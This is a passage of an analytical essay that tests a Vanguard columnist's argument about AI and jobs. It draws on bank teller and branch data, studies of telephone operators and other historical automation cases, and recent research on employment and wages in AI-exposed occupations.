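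The two surveys offered different answer choices. The reported answers for 2007 were branches, online banking, ATMs, mail and telephone, with nothing for mobile apps. Ipsos-Reid questioned 1,000 consumers in 2007, according to Finextra's *Generations clash over bank channel preferences* (2007), while Morning Consult interviewed its 2025 sample online. The 9% could be slightly low because an online survey may miss some of the people most attached to branches.

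A bigger problem is that the association repeated its survey many times between those years, and the comparison leaves those results out. Finextra's *americans prefer branches over internet for bank communication* gives the results for 2009, The Financial Brand's *Studies Reveal Consumers Still Clinging to Cash and Branches* (2014) gives those for 2013 and 2014, and ATM Marketplace (2017) gives those for 2017. A later release from the American Bankers Association covers 2022.

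| Year | Branch | Online, by computer | Mobile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 36% | 23% | not reported |
| 2009 | 21% | 25% | not reported |
| 2013 | 18% | 39% | 8% |
| 2014 | 21% | 31% | 10% |
| 2017 | 18% | 40% | 26% |
| 2022 | 14% | 27% | 45% |
| 2025 | 9% | 22% | 54% |

More than half of the fall in the branch share, 15 of the 27 percentage points, had happened by 2009, before mobile banking was common enough to appear in the reported results. Sampling or a change in the survey may explain part of such a fast drop, but branches never regained their old share in later figures. Mobile banking's share rose from 8% in 2013 to 26% in 2017, while the branch share was 18% in both years. Branches lost share again only after 2017, as mobile grew, and over the eight years after 2017 online banking by computer lost twice as many points as branches did. Many of the new app users had therefore probably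 switched from banking on a computer rather than at a branch.

These surveys are also a poor guide to how busy tellers were. They record each person's *main* method, so somebody who opens an app every day and visits a branch every Friday counts as a mobile customer. Between 2009 and 2017, the share who mainly used branches fell by only three percentage points, yet the number of full-time tellers fell by about a third. The Chicago Fed, using phone location data, still considers physical branches important.

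The data by age group give Schickling's argument some support. In 2007, 35% of customers aged 35 to 54 mainly used branches. By 2025, most of those people were in the baby-boom generation or Generation X, and only 12% of baby boomers and 10% of Generation X mainly used branches. So people who had been going to branches for decades changed their habits, and the shift was not just due to young customers replacing old ones.

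### Recession, mergers and the pandemic

The financial crisis complicates any account that begins around 2010. Teller employment fell by more than 10% between May 2007 and May 2011, when the number of branches had only just passed its peak. Kiplinger's *Is Your Local Bank Closing?* cites Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia research that dates the trend in branch closures from the recession and finds that COVID-19 made it much worse. Banks may also have had too many branches by then. In its forecast from 2010, the bureau expected growth to slow partly because some areas already had "an abundance of banks".

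Mergers make branch closures easier, since a bank that buys a rival often has two branches on the same street, but something else must explain why banks went from opening branches to closing them. The FDIC's *Statistics At A Glance* lists 7,658 insured institutions in 2010 and 4,336 in 2025, a fall of 43%. But the number of institutions had also fallen from 8,833 in 2005 to 8,012 in 2009, while the number of branches rose to a record.

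The decline in teller jobs clearly sped up with the pandemic. The Bureau of Labor Statistics estimated that there were 423,570 tellers in May 2020 and 340,820 in May 2023. Each estimate pools three years of survey responses, so the earlier one mostly describes the years before COVID-19 and the later one the years after it arrived. Teller jobs fell about 7% a year between the two, compared with less than 3% a year from 2011 to 2020. NCRC found that banks were closing a net 200 branches a month through much of 2021 and 2022, and about 50 a month in 2024.

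The pandemic's effect on teller jobs can't be neatly separated from mobile banking's. Lockdowns closed lobbies, but customers could stay away only because they had another way to bank, and many never came back. If the same shutdown had happened in 1995, customers would probably have lined up at the counter when it ended. The pandemic does undermine the idea that phones set off a steady decline in 2010, because over a third of the teller jobs lost since then disappeared between the 2020 and 2023 surveys.

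### Evidence from the spread of mobile networks

National totals can't separate these causes, because they all affected the country at about the same time. A better test compares places that got fast mobile internet early with places that got it years later. In *Bank Competition amid digital disruption*, Jiang, Yu and Zhang use maps of 3G coverage across the whole country, in one-kilometre squares, from 2007 to 2018. They combine the maps with branch records and a survey of 33,000 households that the FDIC has conducted every other year since 2009.

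Their method is called difference-in-differences. In an invented example, a county that gets 3G goes from 100 branches to 88, while a similar county that doesn't have 3G yet goes from 100 to 97. The method attributes three of the first county's 12 lost branches to whatever affected both counties, such as the recession, and estimates that 3G caused the other nine.

An early draft of the study estimated that a county had 8.7% fewer branches after going from no 3G coverage to full coverage. The result held when the researchers compared the same bank in the same county over time. Tech-savvy households took up mobile banking when 3G arrived, and branch networks shrank most in younger counties. That pattern is hard to explain by recession or mergers alone, and is the best evidence for Schickling's second premise.

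An 8.7% fall in branches is a little over a third of the 24% drop since 2009. If teller jobs fell by the same percentage, 3G would account for about 49,000 of the 221,000 lost since 2010. This estimate is very rough and probably too low for mobile banking as a whole. The study ends in 2018 and covers 3G but not the faster networks that followed. It also measures only differences between places, so it would miss much of the effect if a bank cut branches everywhere because its customers nationally were moving to an app. And because it counts branches, it doesn't capture job losses at those that stayed open with fewer tellers, such as three instead of five.

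The reverse worry is that phone companies built 3G first in places where branches were going to close anyway, perhaps because residents were richer or more mobile. Evidence from Brazil makes this a little less troubling. *The impact of information and communication technologies on banks, credit, and savings* finds that the arrival of 4G there reduced the number of branches by an average of 11% over five years, relative to places without it. Up to 6% of private banks left local markets altogether. Brazil's banking system is different from America's, so the similar size of the two estimates may be a coincidence, but both show a decline in branches.

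Banks' reasons for closing branches complicate the answer. In *The Decline of Bank Branching*, Narayanan, Ratnadiwakara and Strahan (2025) studied American branch openings and closings from 2001 to 2023 and concluded that the main driver was the "deposit franchise", the profit a bank makes by paying depositors less than the market rate. In an invented example, a branch with $50 million in deposits earns $1.5 million a year if it pays 1% when the market rate is 4%. If its customers shop around and the bank has to pay 3.5%, the branch earns $250,000, which may not cover the rent and wages.

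Customers who shop around for interest rates also tend to bank digitally, and the Richmond Fed (2025) explains that they place less value on having a branch nearby. A simple comparison of closures with app use would therefore confuse the two traits. The traits are connected, though, because an app makes it easier to compare rates and move money. Narayanan and colleagues also find that banks *open* more branches in the same rate-sensitive areas, because a bank new to the area can win those customers. This fits badly with the idea that phones simply made branches unnecessary.

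Some customers still needed the branches that closed. *Bank Competition Amid Digital Disruption*, the published version of the 3G study, finds that banks that relied less on branches closed them and competed on price, while those that relied more on branches kept them and took wider margins. The UCLA Anderson Review reports that among households with incomes below $30,000, the share with no bank account or inadequate access to banking rose by more than 31% for older people and fell by nearly 45% for younger people.

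The evidence supports a weaker version of the premise. Mobile banking caused a meaningful part of the fall in branches, and very likely in tellers, but web banking and the recession came first, and the pandemic greatly accelerated the decline. David Oks's account, which gives the iPhone the central role, has the same timing problem.

### What happened to the tellers

Schickling expects the AI equivalent of mobile banking to reshape workers' roles "rather than removing them from the equation". Mobile banking itself moved many people out of teller work. The question is whether new work made up for the lost teller jobs.

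Schickling gives no numbers for the new digital jobs he credits to mobile banking, so readers can't tell whether it created 20,000 or 300,000. The numbers would be hard to get from official statistics. Of the four occupations he names, only cybersecurity analysts closely match a government category, and they work in every industry, so most of their growth has nothing to do with banking apps.

The American Bankers Association says banks employ about 2.1 million people. If that total stayed level while tellers lost 221,000 jobs over fifteen years, all other bank employment must have grown by about 14%, which is plausible. But a bank can keep its headcount steady without reshaping anyone's role, for example by replacing a teller in Ohio with a software engineer in Seattle.

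The best evidence on tellers' own careers comes from the Burning Glass Institute, which studies work histories and job advertisements. Kiernan's *The Case of the Vanishing Teller* reports that only 4% of tellers move into higher-paid roles such as loan officer. Although 64% are promoted within three years, many of those promotions are small steps such as teller to senior teller, and most add only about $6,750 a year. Education is a large part of the obstacle, since about 83% of tellers have no bachelor's degree and most of the occupations they commonly move into usually require one.

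The new digital jobs are even harder for former tellers to get. Kiernan finds that 76% of workers in financial technology companies have a bachelor's degree, and that branch banking employs eight times as many people as those companies do. Banks also have their own digital departments, so these figures do not cover all the new jobs, but they give little reason to think that many former tellers are now payment-platform engineers.

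The case that jobs were reshaped is stronger inside the branch. Banks have created "universal bankers" and "relationship bankers", who handle some transactions but also explain loans and sell products. Kiernan says these roles are in many ways replacing the teller's. If a bank retrains a teller and changes the job title, the official count records a lost teller job even though the same person still works at the branch. Some of the 221,000 must be cases like this, though Kiernan does not estimate how many. But advertised salaries for the new roles have fallen from nearly $70,000 in the early 2010s to around $52,000. The early postings may have been for more senior people.

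Median pay for the remaining tellers rose from $22,920 in 2007 to $43,030 in 2025, an increase of 88%, while consumer prices rose by roughly 55%. We would expect this if the simpler work had gone and the harder work remained, though a general shortage of workers for low-paid jobs after the pandemic could also have produced much of the increase.

Banks probably cut most teller jobs through turnover rather than layoffs. The bureau expects about 26,800 openings for tellers each year until 2035, all to replace people who change occupation or leave the labour force. If banks fill those openings while the occupation shrinks by about 4,500 jobs a year, some 31,000 tellers must be leaving annually, or about one in ten. As in the 1990s, that much turnover lets banks cut jobs without many layoffs, and the people harmed are largely those who would otherwise have been hired. Kiernan finds that advertisements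 for teller jobs have dropped by almost two-thirds since 2010, a much steeper fall than in the number of tellers. Those jobs had been a common way into banking for workers without a degree.

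## Does reorganised work, and not task automation, cost jobs?

Schickling's third premise generalises from the history of bank tellers. "Isolated task automation rarely results in large-scale job losses," Schickling writes, adding that serious disruption more often comes when firms combine a technology with new workflows, business models and institutions. Either claim could be true without the other, and several well-documented cases are evidence against one of them.

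### What counts as reorganisation

In task automation, a machine does a task that a person used to do, and the rest of the process stays the same. In a reorganisation of work, the process itself changes, and some tasks no longer need to be done at all. Employment figures can look much the same when machines take over every task in an occupation, or when customers want less of what it produces. The table shows all four changes for a hypothetical clerk who checks suppliers' invoices against a company's orders.

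| Change | What happens to the clerk's work |
|---|---|
| Task automation | Software matches invoices to orders, and the clerk deals with those that don't match |
| Full automation of the occupation | Software also settles the mismatches and answers suppliers' questions |
| Reorganisation of work | The company pays automatically when goods arrive, so suppliers stop sending invoices |
| Fall in demand | The company buys less, so fewer invoices arrive |

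After the reorganisation, the company would still buy and pay for as much as before, but it would feel like a fall in demand to the clerk because the invoices would stop coming. Bank customers likewise kept paying bills and depositing cheques after they stopped going to the counter.

Writers on technology often blur these differences. *Another Take on Automation*, published by the Center for Global Development, criticises economists for grouping several distinct patterns of computerisation under the word "automation". Schickling does separate two of them, but his column defines neither.

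### Oks's argument

David Oks had already contrasted the cash machine with the phone in *Why ATMs didn’t kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did* (2026). His essay came out on March 10, and Vanguard first published Schickling's column on July 22. Fortune (2026) quoted the essay's thesis in May: "It is paradigm replacement, not task automation, that actually displaces workers."

Oks uses "paradigm" to mean a whole way of getting something done, such as banking through branches. An established way of working keeps creating work that only people can do. Cash machines left branch banking in place, so tellers still had customers to help, but the phone removed most customers' need for a branch. The newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge repeats the example in Oks's essay of Bank of America, which closed 40% of its branches between 2008 and 2025.

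Oks gives a reason for the rule, which Schickling's column mostly doesn't, but draws a less reassuring conclusion from it. The essay's closing passage, reprinted on the blog (Roughly) Daily, calls the ATM parable "a comforting narrative" and "only the first half of the story". Oks is optimistic about humanity's future in general, but cannot quite see why fully automated future organisations would need people. If jobs are safe today because firms are full of work that machines can't do, they might not be safe in a firm designed around AI from the start.

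### Why automating one task can make the others more valuable

Economists say human work persists because tasks depend on one another. Autor applied Michael Kremer's O-ring model to tellers. In this model, named after the failed seal that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, one bad step ruins the whole product.

Suppose a service has five steps and each goes right 90% of the time. The whole service then succeeds 59% of the time (0.9⁵). Improving the last step to 99% would raise that success rate by 5.9 percentage points. If machines first raised the other four steps to 99%, the same improvement would add 8.6 points, nearly 50% more. An employer should then be willing to pay more for a person who does the last step well.

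In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) add the worker's time to this model. Workers who no longer do some tasks can spend more time on the rest and do them better, so their income can rise even as machines take over part of the job. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that AI exposure scores will overstate job losses wherever tasks depend on one another, because the scores add up tasks as if they were independent.

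The argument is stronger on the value of the remaining work than on how many people will do it. Gans's *The Last Ten Per Cent* starts from a remark by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, that if AI automates 90% of a job, everyone will do the other 10%. If that 10% takes a tenth of the time the whole job used to take for each client, a firm would need ten times as many clients to keep everyone busy, or would have to spend much longer on each. Gans thinks either is possible, and so is a smaller workforce. When software takes over an accounting clerk's routine bookkeeping, the remaining work may require more expertise, so that wages rise while employment falls.

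The workers who gain may also be different from those who lose. *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (Gans, 2026) shows that a firm can keep a top job while eliminating the less expert job that used to include the automated task. For example, a law firm that automates document review might keep all its partners but hire fewer of the juniors who used to do it.

### Telephone operators

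Schickling treats switchboard operators as an exception because their work was so narrow. They are also one of the best-studied cases of automation. In the early twentieth century, an operator connected each call by plugging wires into a board. Dial telephones let callers connect calls themselves, because each turn of the dial moved switching equipment at the exchange. In 1920, operators made up about 2% of working women in the United States, and 4% of young, white, American-born working women.

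Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, compared more than 2,800 small and medium-sized cities, of which 261 switched to dial telephone service by 1940. Similar places often switched at very different times. Lawrence, Massachusetts, got dial service in 1924, while Lowell, a similar mill town ten miles away, did not get it until 1939. After a city switched, the number of operators aged 16 to 25 immediately fell by 50% to 80%.

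Feigenbaum and Gross followed about 27,000 women who already had these jobs from one census to the next, using family trees from a genealogy website because many women changed their names when they married. They compared these operators with similar working women from the same neighbourhoods. Ten years later, operators whose city had switched were 8 percentage points less likely to be operators than they would otherwise have been. Those over 25 were about 7 points less likely to be working at all. Among those still in work, the switch raised the chance of having moved to a lower-paid occupation by about 10 points.

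Young women who reached working age after the switch did much better. Their overall employment rate hardly changed, although operators' share of their jobs fell by 1.5 percentage points. The share in secretarial work rose by about 0.5 points and the share in restaurant work by about 0.8. The youngest were more likely to work in restaurants, which paid less. The employment estimate is not quite precise enough, at the usual standard of statistical confidence, to rule out a fall as large as the loss of operator jobs.

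*Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage*, a reply to another of Oks's essays, warns that a labour market can keep people employed and still become worse for them. The older operators are a good example, and a total employment figure for their cities would not have shown that they were worse off.

Telephone companies also usually raised their rates when they introduced dial service, citing the cost of the equipment to justify the increase to regulators. There was therefore little chance for lower costs to lead to expansion and so to more jobs, as in Bessen's explanation for tellers.

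All this fits Schickling's exception, but the history of the technology complicates it. An inventor had devised automatic switching by 1889, but AT&T, the dominant American telephone company, didn't install its first dial telephones until 1919 and replaced its last manual exchange in 1978. In *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2021) attribute much of the early delay to the operators' central role in the business. Prices, billing, accounting and equipment had all developed around manual switching, so AT&T had to change much of the company before automatic switching was worthwhile. The later delay had more to do with cost, since the machines saved little money in small towns.

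So the operators lost their jobs to both task automation and reorganised work. Calls still had to be connected, but a machine now did it, which is task automation in the strict sense. But AT&T could not automate even this narrow task without reorganising the work around it. Schickling could cite the case as either an exception to his rule or an example of it, so it is a poor test of the rule.

### Elevators, farms and looms

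Elevator operators are a clearer case. According to Quartz, Bessen found that elevator operator was the only one of the 270 occupations in the 1950 census that automation had mostly eliminated. Fox News adds that 32 others disappeared because demand fell and five, such as telegraph operator, because their technology became obsolete. Automatic elevators existed by about 1900, but the public took another five decades to feel comfortable riding in them, so the change in passengers' habits seems to have mattered more than the invention.

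The count seems to support both halves of Schickling's rule. Automation almost never eliminated an occupation, and the loss of the telegraph operators looks like Oks's paradigm replacement. But complete disappearance is a very strict test, since an occupation that shrinks by 90% still counts as a survivor. Bank tellers certainly count as survivors, and telephone operators presumably do too. The count also gives little information about the 32 occupations that lost their customers, some of whom may have switched to a new technology.

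Farming is a more serious problem for the claim that automating tasks seldom costs many jobs. It accounted for 40% of American employment at the start of the twentieth century and accounts for less than 2% today, according to Deming, Ong and Summers (2024). Tractors and harvesters took over tasks such as ploughing and reaping on farms that still grew much the same crops. People do not eat much more when food gets cheaper, so farms no longer needed most of the labour saved on each bushel. Farms also merged and specialised, and Schickling could fairly reply that a century of mechanisation was not "isolated", but much of the job loss still came from machines doing old tasks faster.

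In weaving, by contrast, the number of factory weavers grew, even though Bessen estimates that nineteenth-century machines automated 98% of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth. With 2% of the labour left in each yard, factories had to sell 50 times as much cloth to keep the same number of weavers. They sold even more, because cloth had been so expensive that most people owned very little clothing.

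The power loom also reorganised work, by moving weaving from homes and small workshops into factories. Hand weavers who worked at home lost their livelihoods, but factory employment rose, so weaving is a counterexample to the simple version of the second claim, that reorganising work costs jobs. In both farming and weaving, the number of jobs depended heavily on how much more people would buy, which Schickling's rule leaves out.

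### Electricity and other general-purpose technologies

Factory electrification is the usual example of a technology whose effects came only after factories reorganised work. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine drove a long overhead shaft, and belts carried power from the shaft to each machine. The first factories to electrify often just replaced the engine with a big electric motor and kept the shaft. The larger gains came decades later, when each machine in new plants had its own motor and managers could arrange the machines to suit the flow of work.

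The economic historian Paul David made this argument in 1990, and Feigenbaum and Gross cite it as part of what is now almost the standard view of major technologies. It supports Schickling on timing, because an early period with few visible effects is normal, and people who judged electricity by its first twenty years would have badly underestimated it. But the argument is about productivity, so we can't infer from it whether the redesigned factories needed more or fewer workers.

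Schickling also mentions electricity because he expects AI to create new kinds of work if it too becomes a general-purpose technology. Ben-Ishai, Dean and colleagues (2024), in *AI and the Opportunity for Shared Prosperity*, give the usual three criteria for such a technology: it is useful across the economy, leads to further inventions, and keeps improving. They are Google executives and researchers with an obvious interest in the answer, but their view that AI could meet all three criteria is now hard to dispute.

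Deming and colleagues point out that breakthrough general-purpose technologies, such as steam power and electricity, fuelled the great labour-market disruptions of the past, destroying farming jobs and creating factory jobs. If AI belongs in this group, we should expect it to both create and eliminate work, but we can't tell from that alone which will come first or whether the people who lose their jobs will get the new ones.

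General-purpose technologies do not reliably bring upheaval to the labour market. Schickling lists the personal computer as one, yet by the measure Deming and colleagues use, the years from 1990 to 2017 were the most stable in nearly 150 years of American labour-market history.

The telephone study gives Schickling some evidence for new work. Most of the growth in secretarial jobs after a city switched to dial came in industries that had not previously employed secretaries, which Feigenbaum and Gross interpret as employers finding new uses for workers who had become available. But the switch removed only about 2% of young women's jobs in each city, and the dial telephone could not do secretarial work. Ben-Ishai and colleagues note that modern AI learns from examples instead of needing step-by-step instructions. It may therefore be able to do some of the new work too.

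### Can anyone tell in advance?

A critic could object that the rule predicts nothing because it can be made to fit any outcome. We can say that a technology only automated tasks if the occupation survives, and that it reorganised work if the occupation shrinks. In 1980 an observer could reasonably have called the cash machine the end of branch banking, since a machine in a supermarket let customers get cash without visiting a branch. Equally, we could describe depositing a cheque by phone as the automation of one of a teller's tasks. Even in 2010, government forecasters who knew about mobile banking did not foresee the fall in teller jobs.

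The best reply is that we can ask specific questions before the jobs go. Gans suggests six:

1. Are the exposed tasks peripheral, expert or essential?
2. How much expertise will the remaining work require?
3. Will workers use the time they save to do that work better?
4. Will firms redraw the job?
5. How much will demand grow if the service becomes cheaper or improves?
6. What do the available data miss?

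Most of these questions can be answered without knowing the eventual outcome. Telephone operators, for instance, spent most of the working day on one task, and the telephone companies had little reason to cut prices.

Feigenbaum and Gross report that AT&T projected in the 1910s that automatic equipment would cut the number of telephone operators in large cities by up to 80%. Their own estimate of a 50% to 80% fall covers young operators in smaller cities, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but the company was clearly right about the scale. Predictions of the timing were much worse. In 1940, a witness at congressional hearings raised the prospect of complete mechanisation within a few years, but it took another 38 years.

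AT&T also had advantages that nobody has with AI. It made its own equipment, employed the operators and helped decide when each city would switch, and its machine did only one thing. Forecasters of AI's effects have to guess what thousands of firms will do with a technology that keeps changing. Gans's fourth question, whether firms will redesign the job, is a large part of what forecasters are trying to predict. The objection is therefore wrong if it means that prediction is impossible, but it does show that calling the present an "ATM phase" is a judgement about the future as well as a description of what AI does now.

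### When automated tasks add up

The other serious objection is that automating enough tasks eventually amounts to reorganising the work. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) explains how this could happen. It treats a job as a sequence of steps, some of which AI can perform with a certain chance of success. If AI does a single step, a person has to check the result. If it does several steps in a row, the person only has to check the last result.

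A simplified example with invented numbers shows why this matters. Suppose each check takes 12 minutes, whether it covers one step or two, and the AI has to redo the checked work whenever it fails. If the AI gets each step right with probability *p*, checking two steps separately takes an average of 24/*p* minutes, and checking only the final result takes an average of 12/*p*² minutes. At a success rate of 40%, separate checks take 60 minutes and checking only the final result takes 75. At 50%, both take 48 minutes. At 90%, separate checks take about 27 minutes and checking only the final result takes about 15.

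A firm in this example would change its process as soon as the AI's success rate passed 50%, even if the AI had been improving slowly and steadily. Nobody would then need to check the first step, so the process would have one fewer human task. This is a reorganisation by the definition above, and better task automation alone caused it. Demirer and colleagues also show that a firm may give AI a step that a person would do more cheaply, because handing it back would interrupt the sequence and require another check.

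Their evidence suggests that people already use AI in this way. They combined lists of occupational tasks with data on how people use Anthropic's models, and found that the steps AI performs occur next to one another more often than chance would produce. The same kind of step is also more likely to go to AI when the steps next to it do. They had to use a language model to put many of the tasks in order, but they found similar patterns in business processes that practitioners had documented. The study measures how people use AI and has no data on job losses.

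In Schickling's defence, his rule covers only *isolated* task automation, and a long chain of automated steps is not isolated. The occupation may also survive in a different form, because a person still checks the final result and customers still want the service. Both points are fair, but the first makes the rule much less reassuring. Cash machines could do only a few of a teller's tasks, and they did not gradually become able to do the others. AI systems can already do many neighbouring tasks in office jobs and are improving quickly, so the gap between the two phases may be shorter than it was in banking.

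The rule is more defensible with conditions. Automating a task eliminates few jobs when the rest of the work still needs people and customers will buy much more of a cheaper or better service. It can eliminate a great many when either condition fails, as happened with telephone operators and farm workers. Reorganisation is especially dangerous for an occupation because it can remove all the remaining human tasks at once, but it can also create more jobs than it destroys, as it did in the weaving factories.

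## Employment in the occupations most exposed to AI

Schickling begins his fourth premise by claiming that employment has not declined widely in occupations exposed to AI. Seven months earlier, in its economic outlook for 2026, his employer Vanguard (2025) had made the stronger claim that the most exposed occupations were "actually outperforming the rest of the labor market" in both job growth and real (inflation-adjusted) wages. Most other researchers also find no collapse in the most exposed occupations. It is much less clear whether these occupations have outperformed the rest, and the evidence on wages is contradictory.

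### Vanguard's study

Vanguard ranked occupations by the share of working hours that current AI systems could automate reasonably well with moderate human supervision. It then adjusted for tasks that involve dealing with customers face to face, leading people or making health care decisions. That adjustment would presumably lower a bank teller's score. *The ‘occupations most exposed to AI automation’ actually outperform the rest* (Burleigh, 2025) lists office clerks, human-resources assistants and data scientists in the high-exposure group.

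Vanguard compared this group with all other occupations before the pandemic and again from the second quarter of 2023 to the second quarter of 2025. The table's last column shows Vanguard's yearly rates for the later period converted into two-year totals.

| | 2015–2019, per year | 2023–2025, per year | 2023–2025, total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs, high exposure | 1.0% | 1.7% | 3.4% |
| Jobs, all others | 1.1% | 0.8% | 1.6% |
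| Real wages, high exposure | 0.1% | 3.8% | 7.7% |
| Real wages, all others | 0.5% | 0.7% | 1.4% |

Axios presented the 1.7% and 3.8% as total growth over the two years, but the heading on Vanguard's chart is "Annualized growth rate". The two-year gap between the groups was therefore about twice as large as Axios reported.

Reports also differ on how many occupations are in the group, because Vanguard gives two numbers on the same page. The main text gives "approximately 100", which Burleigh quotes, while the note under the chart gives "roughly 140", which CNN used. Vanguard doesn't explain the difference. O*NET divides some occupations more finely than employment surveys do, so 140 O*NET entries might match about 100 survey occupations, but that is a guess. The number matters because moving the cut-off by 40 occupations could change the result.

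The job figures support Schickling. Before the pandemic, employment grew at nearly the same rate in the exposed occupations as in the others. Afterwards, growth sped up in the exposed occupations and slowed in the others, which would be hard to explain if AI had already eliminated a large share of exposed jobs.

The group's growth is weaker evidence that AI *helped* these occupations, as Vanguard suggests when it credits AI with making workers more productive. A group can grow while some occupations in it shrink. Hypothetically, if office clerk jobs fell 3% from 1 million and data scientist jobs rose 12% from 500,000, their combined employment would grow by 2%. Vanguard accepts that AI has eliminated jobs in specific occupations.

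The study is also old for such a fast-moving subject. Its data start about six months after ChatGPT's release and end more than a year before Schickling's column. Vanguard argued at the time that language models still struggled with nuanced decisions in real settings, and that wider disruption would require "significant progress". AI has progressed a great deal since mid-2025, so by Vanguard's own reasoning the result needs updating before anyone applies it to late 2026.

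### Can the OEWS show change from year to year?

Vanguard lists the Bureau of Labor Statistics and the Census Bureau among its sources but does not name the survey behind its job and wage figures. The 2025 figures can't have come from the OEWS, the government's employer survey, because its data for that year came out only in May 2026, according to the labour economist Gad Levanon. The most likely source is the CPS, a household survey, because Vanguard's figures are dated by quarter and the Census Bureau conducts the CPS.

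Several other studies of AI use the OEWS, and economists debate whether they should. Guy Berger (2026) discusses the question in a section of *High Frequency Labor Market Indicators (9/24)* headed "AI Exposure, Wage Growth and the Proper Usage of OEWS".

Consecutive editions are difficult to compare because BLS pools three years of responses in each estimate, so the editions overlap. The May 2025 estimates use six half-yearly panels, four of which were also used for May 2024.

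Suppose an occupation has 100,000 jobs through May 2024 and then suddenly drops to 90,000. In a plain average of the panels, the May 2025 estimate would be about 96,700, because four of the six panels predate the drop. The estimate would not reach 90,000 until May 2027. A researcher who compared the 2024 and 2025 estimates would find a loss of 3.3% instead of the true 10%.

Comparing OEWS editions at least three years apart removes the overlap, though each edition still combines three years of data. The May 2022 and May 2025 editions have no panels in common, and all the May 2022 panels predate ChatGPT. Researchers can also pool many occupations to reduce sampling error. The OEWS can therefore show large, lasting changes, but it is poorly suited to dating them or ruling out a recent one.

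OEWS estimates average old responses with new ones, which usually makes a recent fall in employment look smaller. A study that finds a clear fall in these data is therefore more informative than one that finds no change, which may have been done too early.

### Did pay rise or fall?

Vanguard's wage result is its most striking and the hardest to reconcile with other work. Consumer prices rose by a little under 3% a year between mid-2023 and mid-2025, so for real pay in exposed occupations to grow by 3.8% a year, nominal pay would have had to rise by about 14% over the two years.

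The Dallas Fed found a much smaller difference in wage growth. In the 10% of industries most exposed to AI, average weekly wages rose by 8.5% from the autumn of 2022, compared with 7.5% nationally. Pay rose by 16.7% in computer systems design, one of the exposed industries, although employment there trailed the rest of the economy. These figures are for industries, but the Dallas Fed also compared 205 occupations and found no relationship between AI exposure and wage growth.

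Two studies from the summer of 2026 found that greater exposure to AI was associated with lower pay. In *The Wage Effects of Generative AI*, Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín (2026) used OEWS figures for each occupation within each industry. They found that wages in jobs at the 90th percentile of exposure fell 4.9% relative to wages in jobs at the 10th percentile, with no detectable change in employment. In job advertisements and career records from the data company Revelio, the same difference in exposure was associated with a fall of 8.7% in advertised wages and 10.8% in starting wages.

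Edlich and Slok (2026), of the investment firm Apollo, reached a similar conclusion in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*. They followed 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025 and defined exposure by how people actually use Anthropic's AI model Claude. Using difference-in-differences, the same method as the 3G study of bank branches, they detected no effect on employment in high-exposure occupations after 2023, but they found what they call a 6.7% decline in real wage growth in those occupations.

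That phrase could mean that wages ended up 6.7% lower than they would have been, or that wage growth slowed by 6.7%, say from 3% a year to 2.8%. The first meaning fits the paper's other figures better. The paper estimates a loss of $28 billion a year across 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each, which is 6.7% of a $72,000 salary. The second meaning would imply a loss of only about $140 a year on the same salary.

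The estimate for service workers is a decline of 24.3%. It is hard to believe that a technology many firms had barely adopted had such a large effect, and something else probably affected those workers' pay at the same time. The pandemic had disrupted wages far more in low-paid services than in offices, which makes the years just before 2023 an awkward baseline.

Changes in who holds the jobs could explain part of the wage increase Vanguard found. A department with 80 senior workers earning $100,000 and 20 juniors earning $50,000 has an average salary of $90,000. If the firm stops replacing juniors who leave and their number falls to ten, the average rises to about $94,400 without anyone getting a raise. This affects advertised and starting wages less, because they concern new hires. But the same effect should also raise averages in the OEWS, so it can't explain why Azar and colleagues found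 the opposite of Vanguard.

The wage findings matter to Schickling's argument even though his premise is about jobs. Edlich and Slok think firms have taken the gains from AI by holding down pay instead of cutting staff. If they are right, steady employment in exposed occupations is weak evidence that workers there are doing well. By contrast, the pay of the tellers who remained rose faster than prices.

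### Which occupations are exposed?

These studies also disagree because they put different occupations in the exposed group. *Rethinking Automation Risk*, a Chicago Fed working paper by Broady, Dunson and Barr (2026), compares two scores for each occupation. The first is Frey and Osborne's (2017) estimate of how likely computers were to take over the work. The second measures how applicable AI is to the work, based on how people use Microsoft's Copilot assistant. In a presentation of the results, Broady gives management analysts, for example, a risk of only 13% on the first measure but an AI applicability of 35% on the second, which is among the highest. Employment of management analysts grew by 25.9%.

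The contrast is even wider for web developers, who have a risk of 4.2%, the same 35% applicability and employment growth of 28.3%. Over the study period, 2019 to 2024, employment fell in the occupations that Frey and Osborne rated as high or moderate risk and rose in those they rated as low risk. Employment also grew overall in the occupations with the highest AI applicability. A reader could therefore use the same data to argue either that high automation risk predicts job losses or that high AI applicability goes with job growth.

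Levanon finds a similar problem with two of the most widely used AI exposure indexes. The index by Felten, Raj and Seamans ranks managers, analysts and lawyers among the most exposed. Both it and the index by Eloundou and colleagues rate much professional work as at least as exposed as clerical work. Yet in the 2025 OEWS figures, clerical and sales jobs fell sharply, while growth in much professional and managerial employment sped up. One of the two indexes has a positive correlation of 0.28 with job growth. The relationship is weak, accounting for about 8% of the variation between occupations, but we would expect a negative correlation if exposure led to job losses.

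Levanon concludes that the indexes were wrong about which occupations AI would hurt. But AI may have had little to do with these changes, since ordinary office software had been reducing clerical work long before ChatGPT. Either way, an index that counts many growing professions as exposed will make exposed occupations look healthy. The first half of Schickling's fourth premise could therefore be true on that index and false on one that concentrates on clerks.

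Measures of actual AI use can miss occupations that are exposed to it. According to Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning*, several clerical and administrative occupations rank low on current AI use but high on potential exposure. This may be because clerks seldom use chatbots themselves. If their employer buys software that does the filing, a usage-based study could count the resulting job losses as losses in an unexposed occupation.

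Researchers often score exposure by asking a language model which tasks language models can do, and Equitable Growth's *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research but cannot yet tell policymakers the whole story* questions whether a chatbot can assess its own capabilities accurately. The scores also depend on how researchers divide jobs into tasks. In August 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics published its own classification, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*, which combines several existing measures. A combined score depends less on any one method, but it can't correct errors that the methods share.

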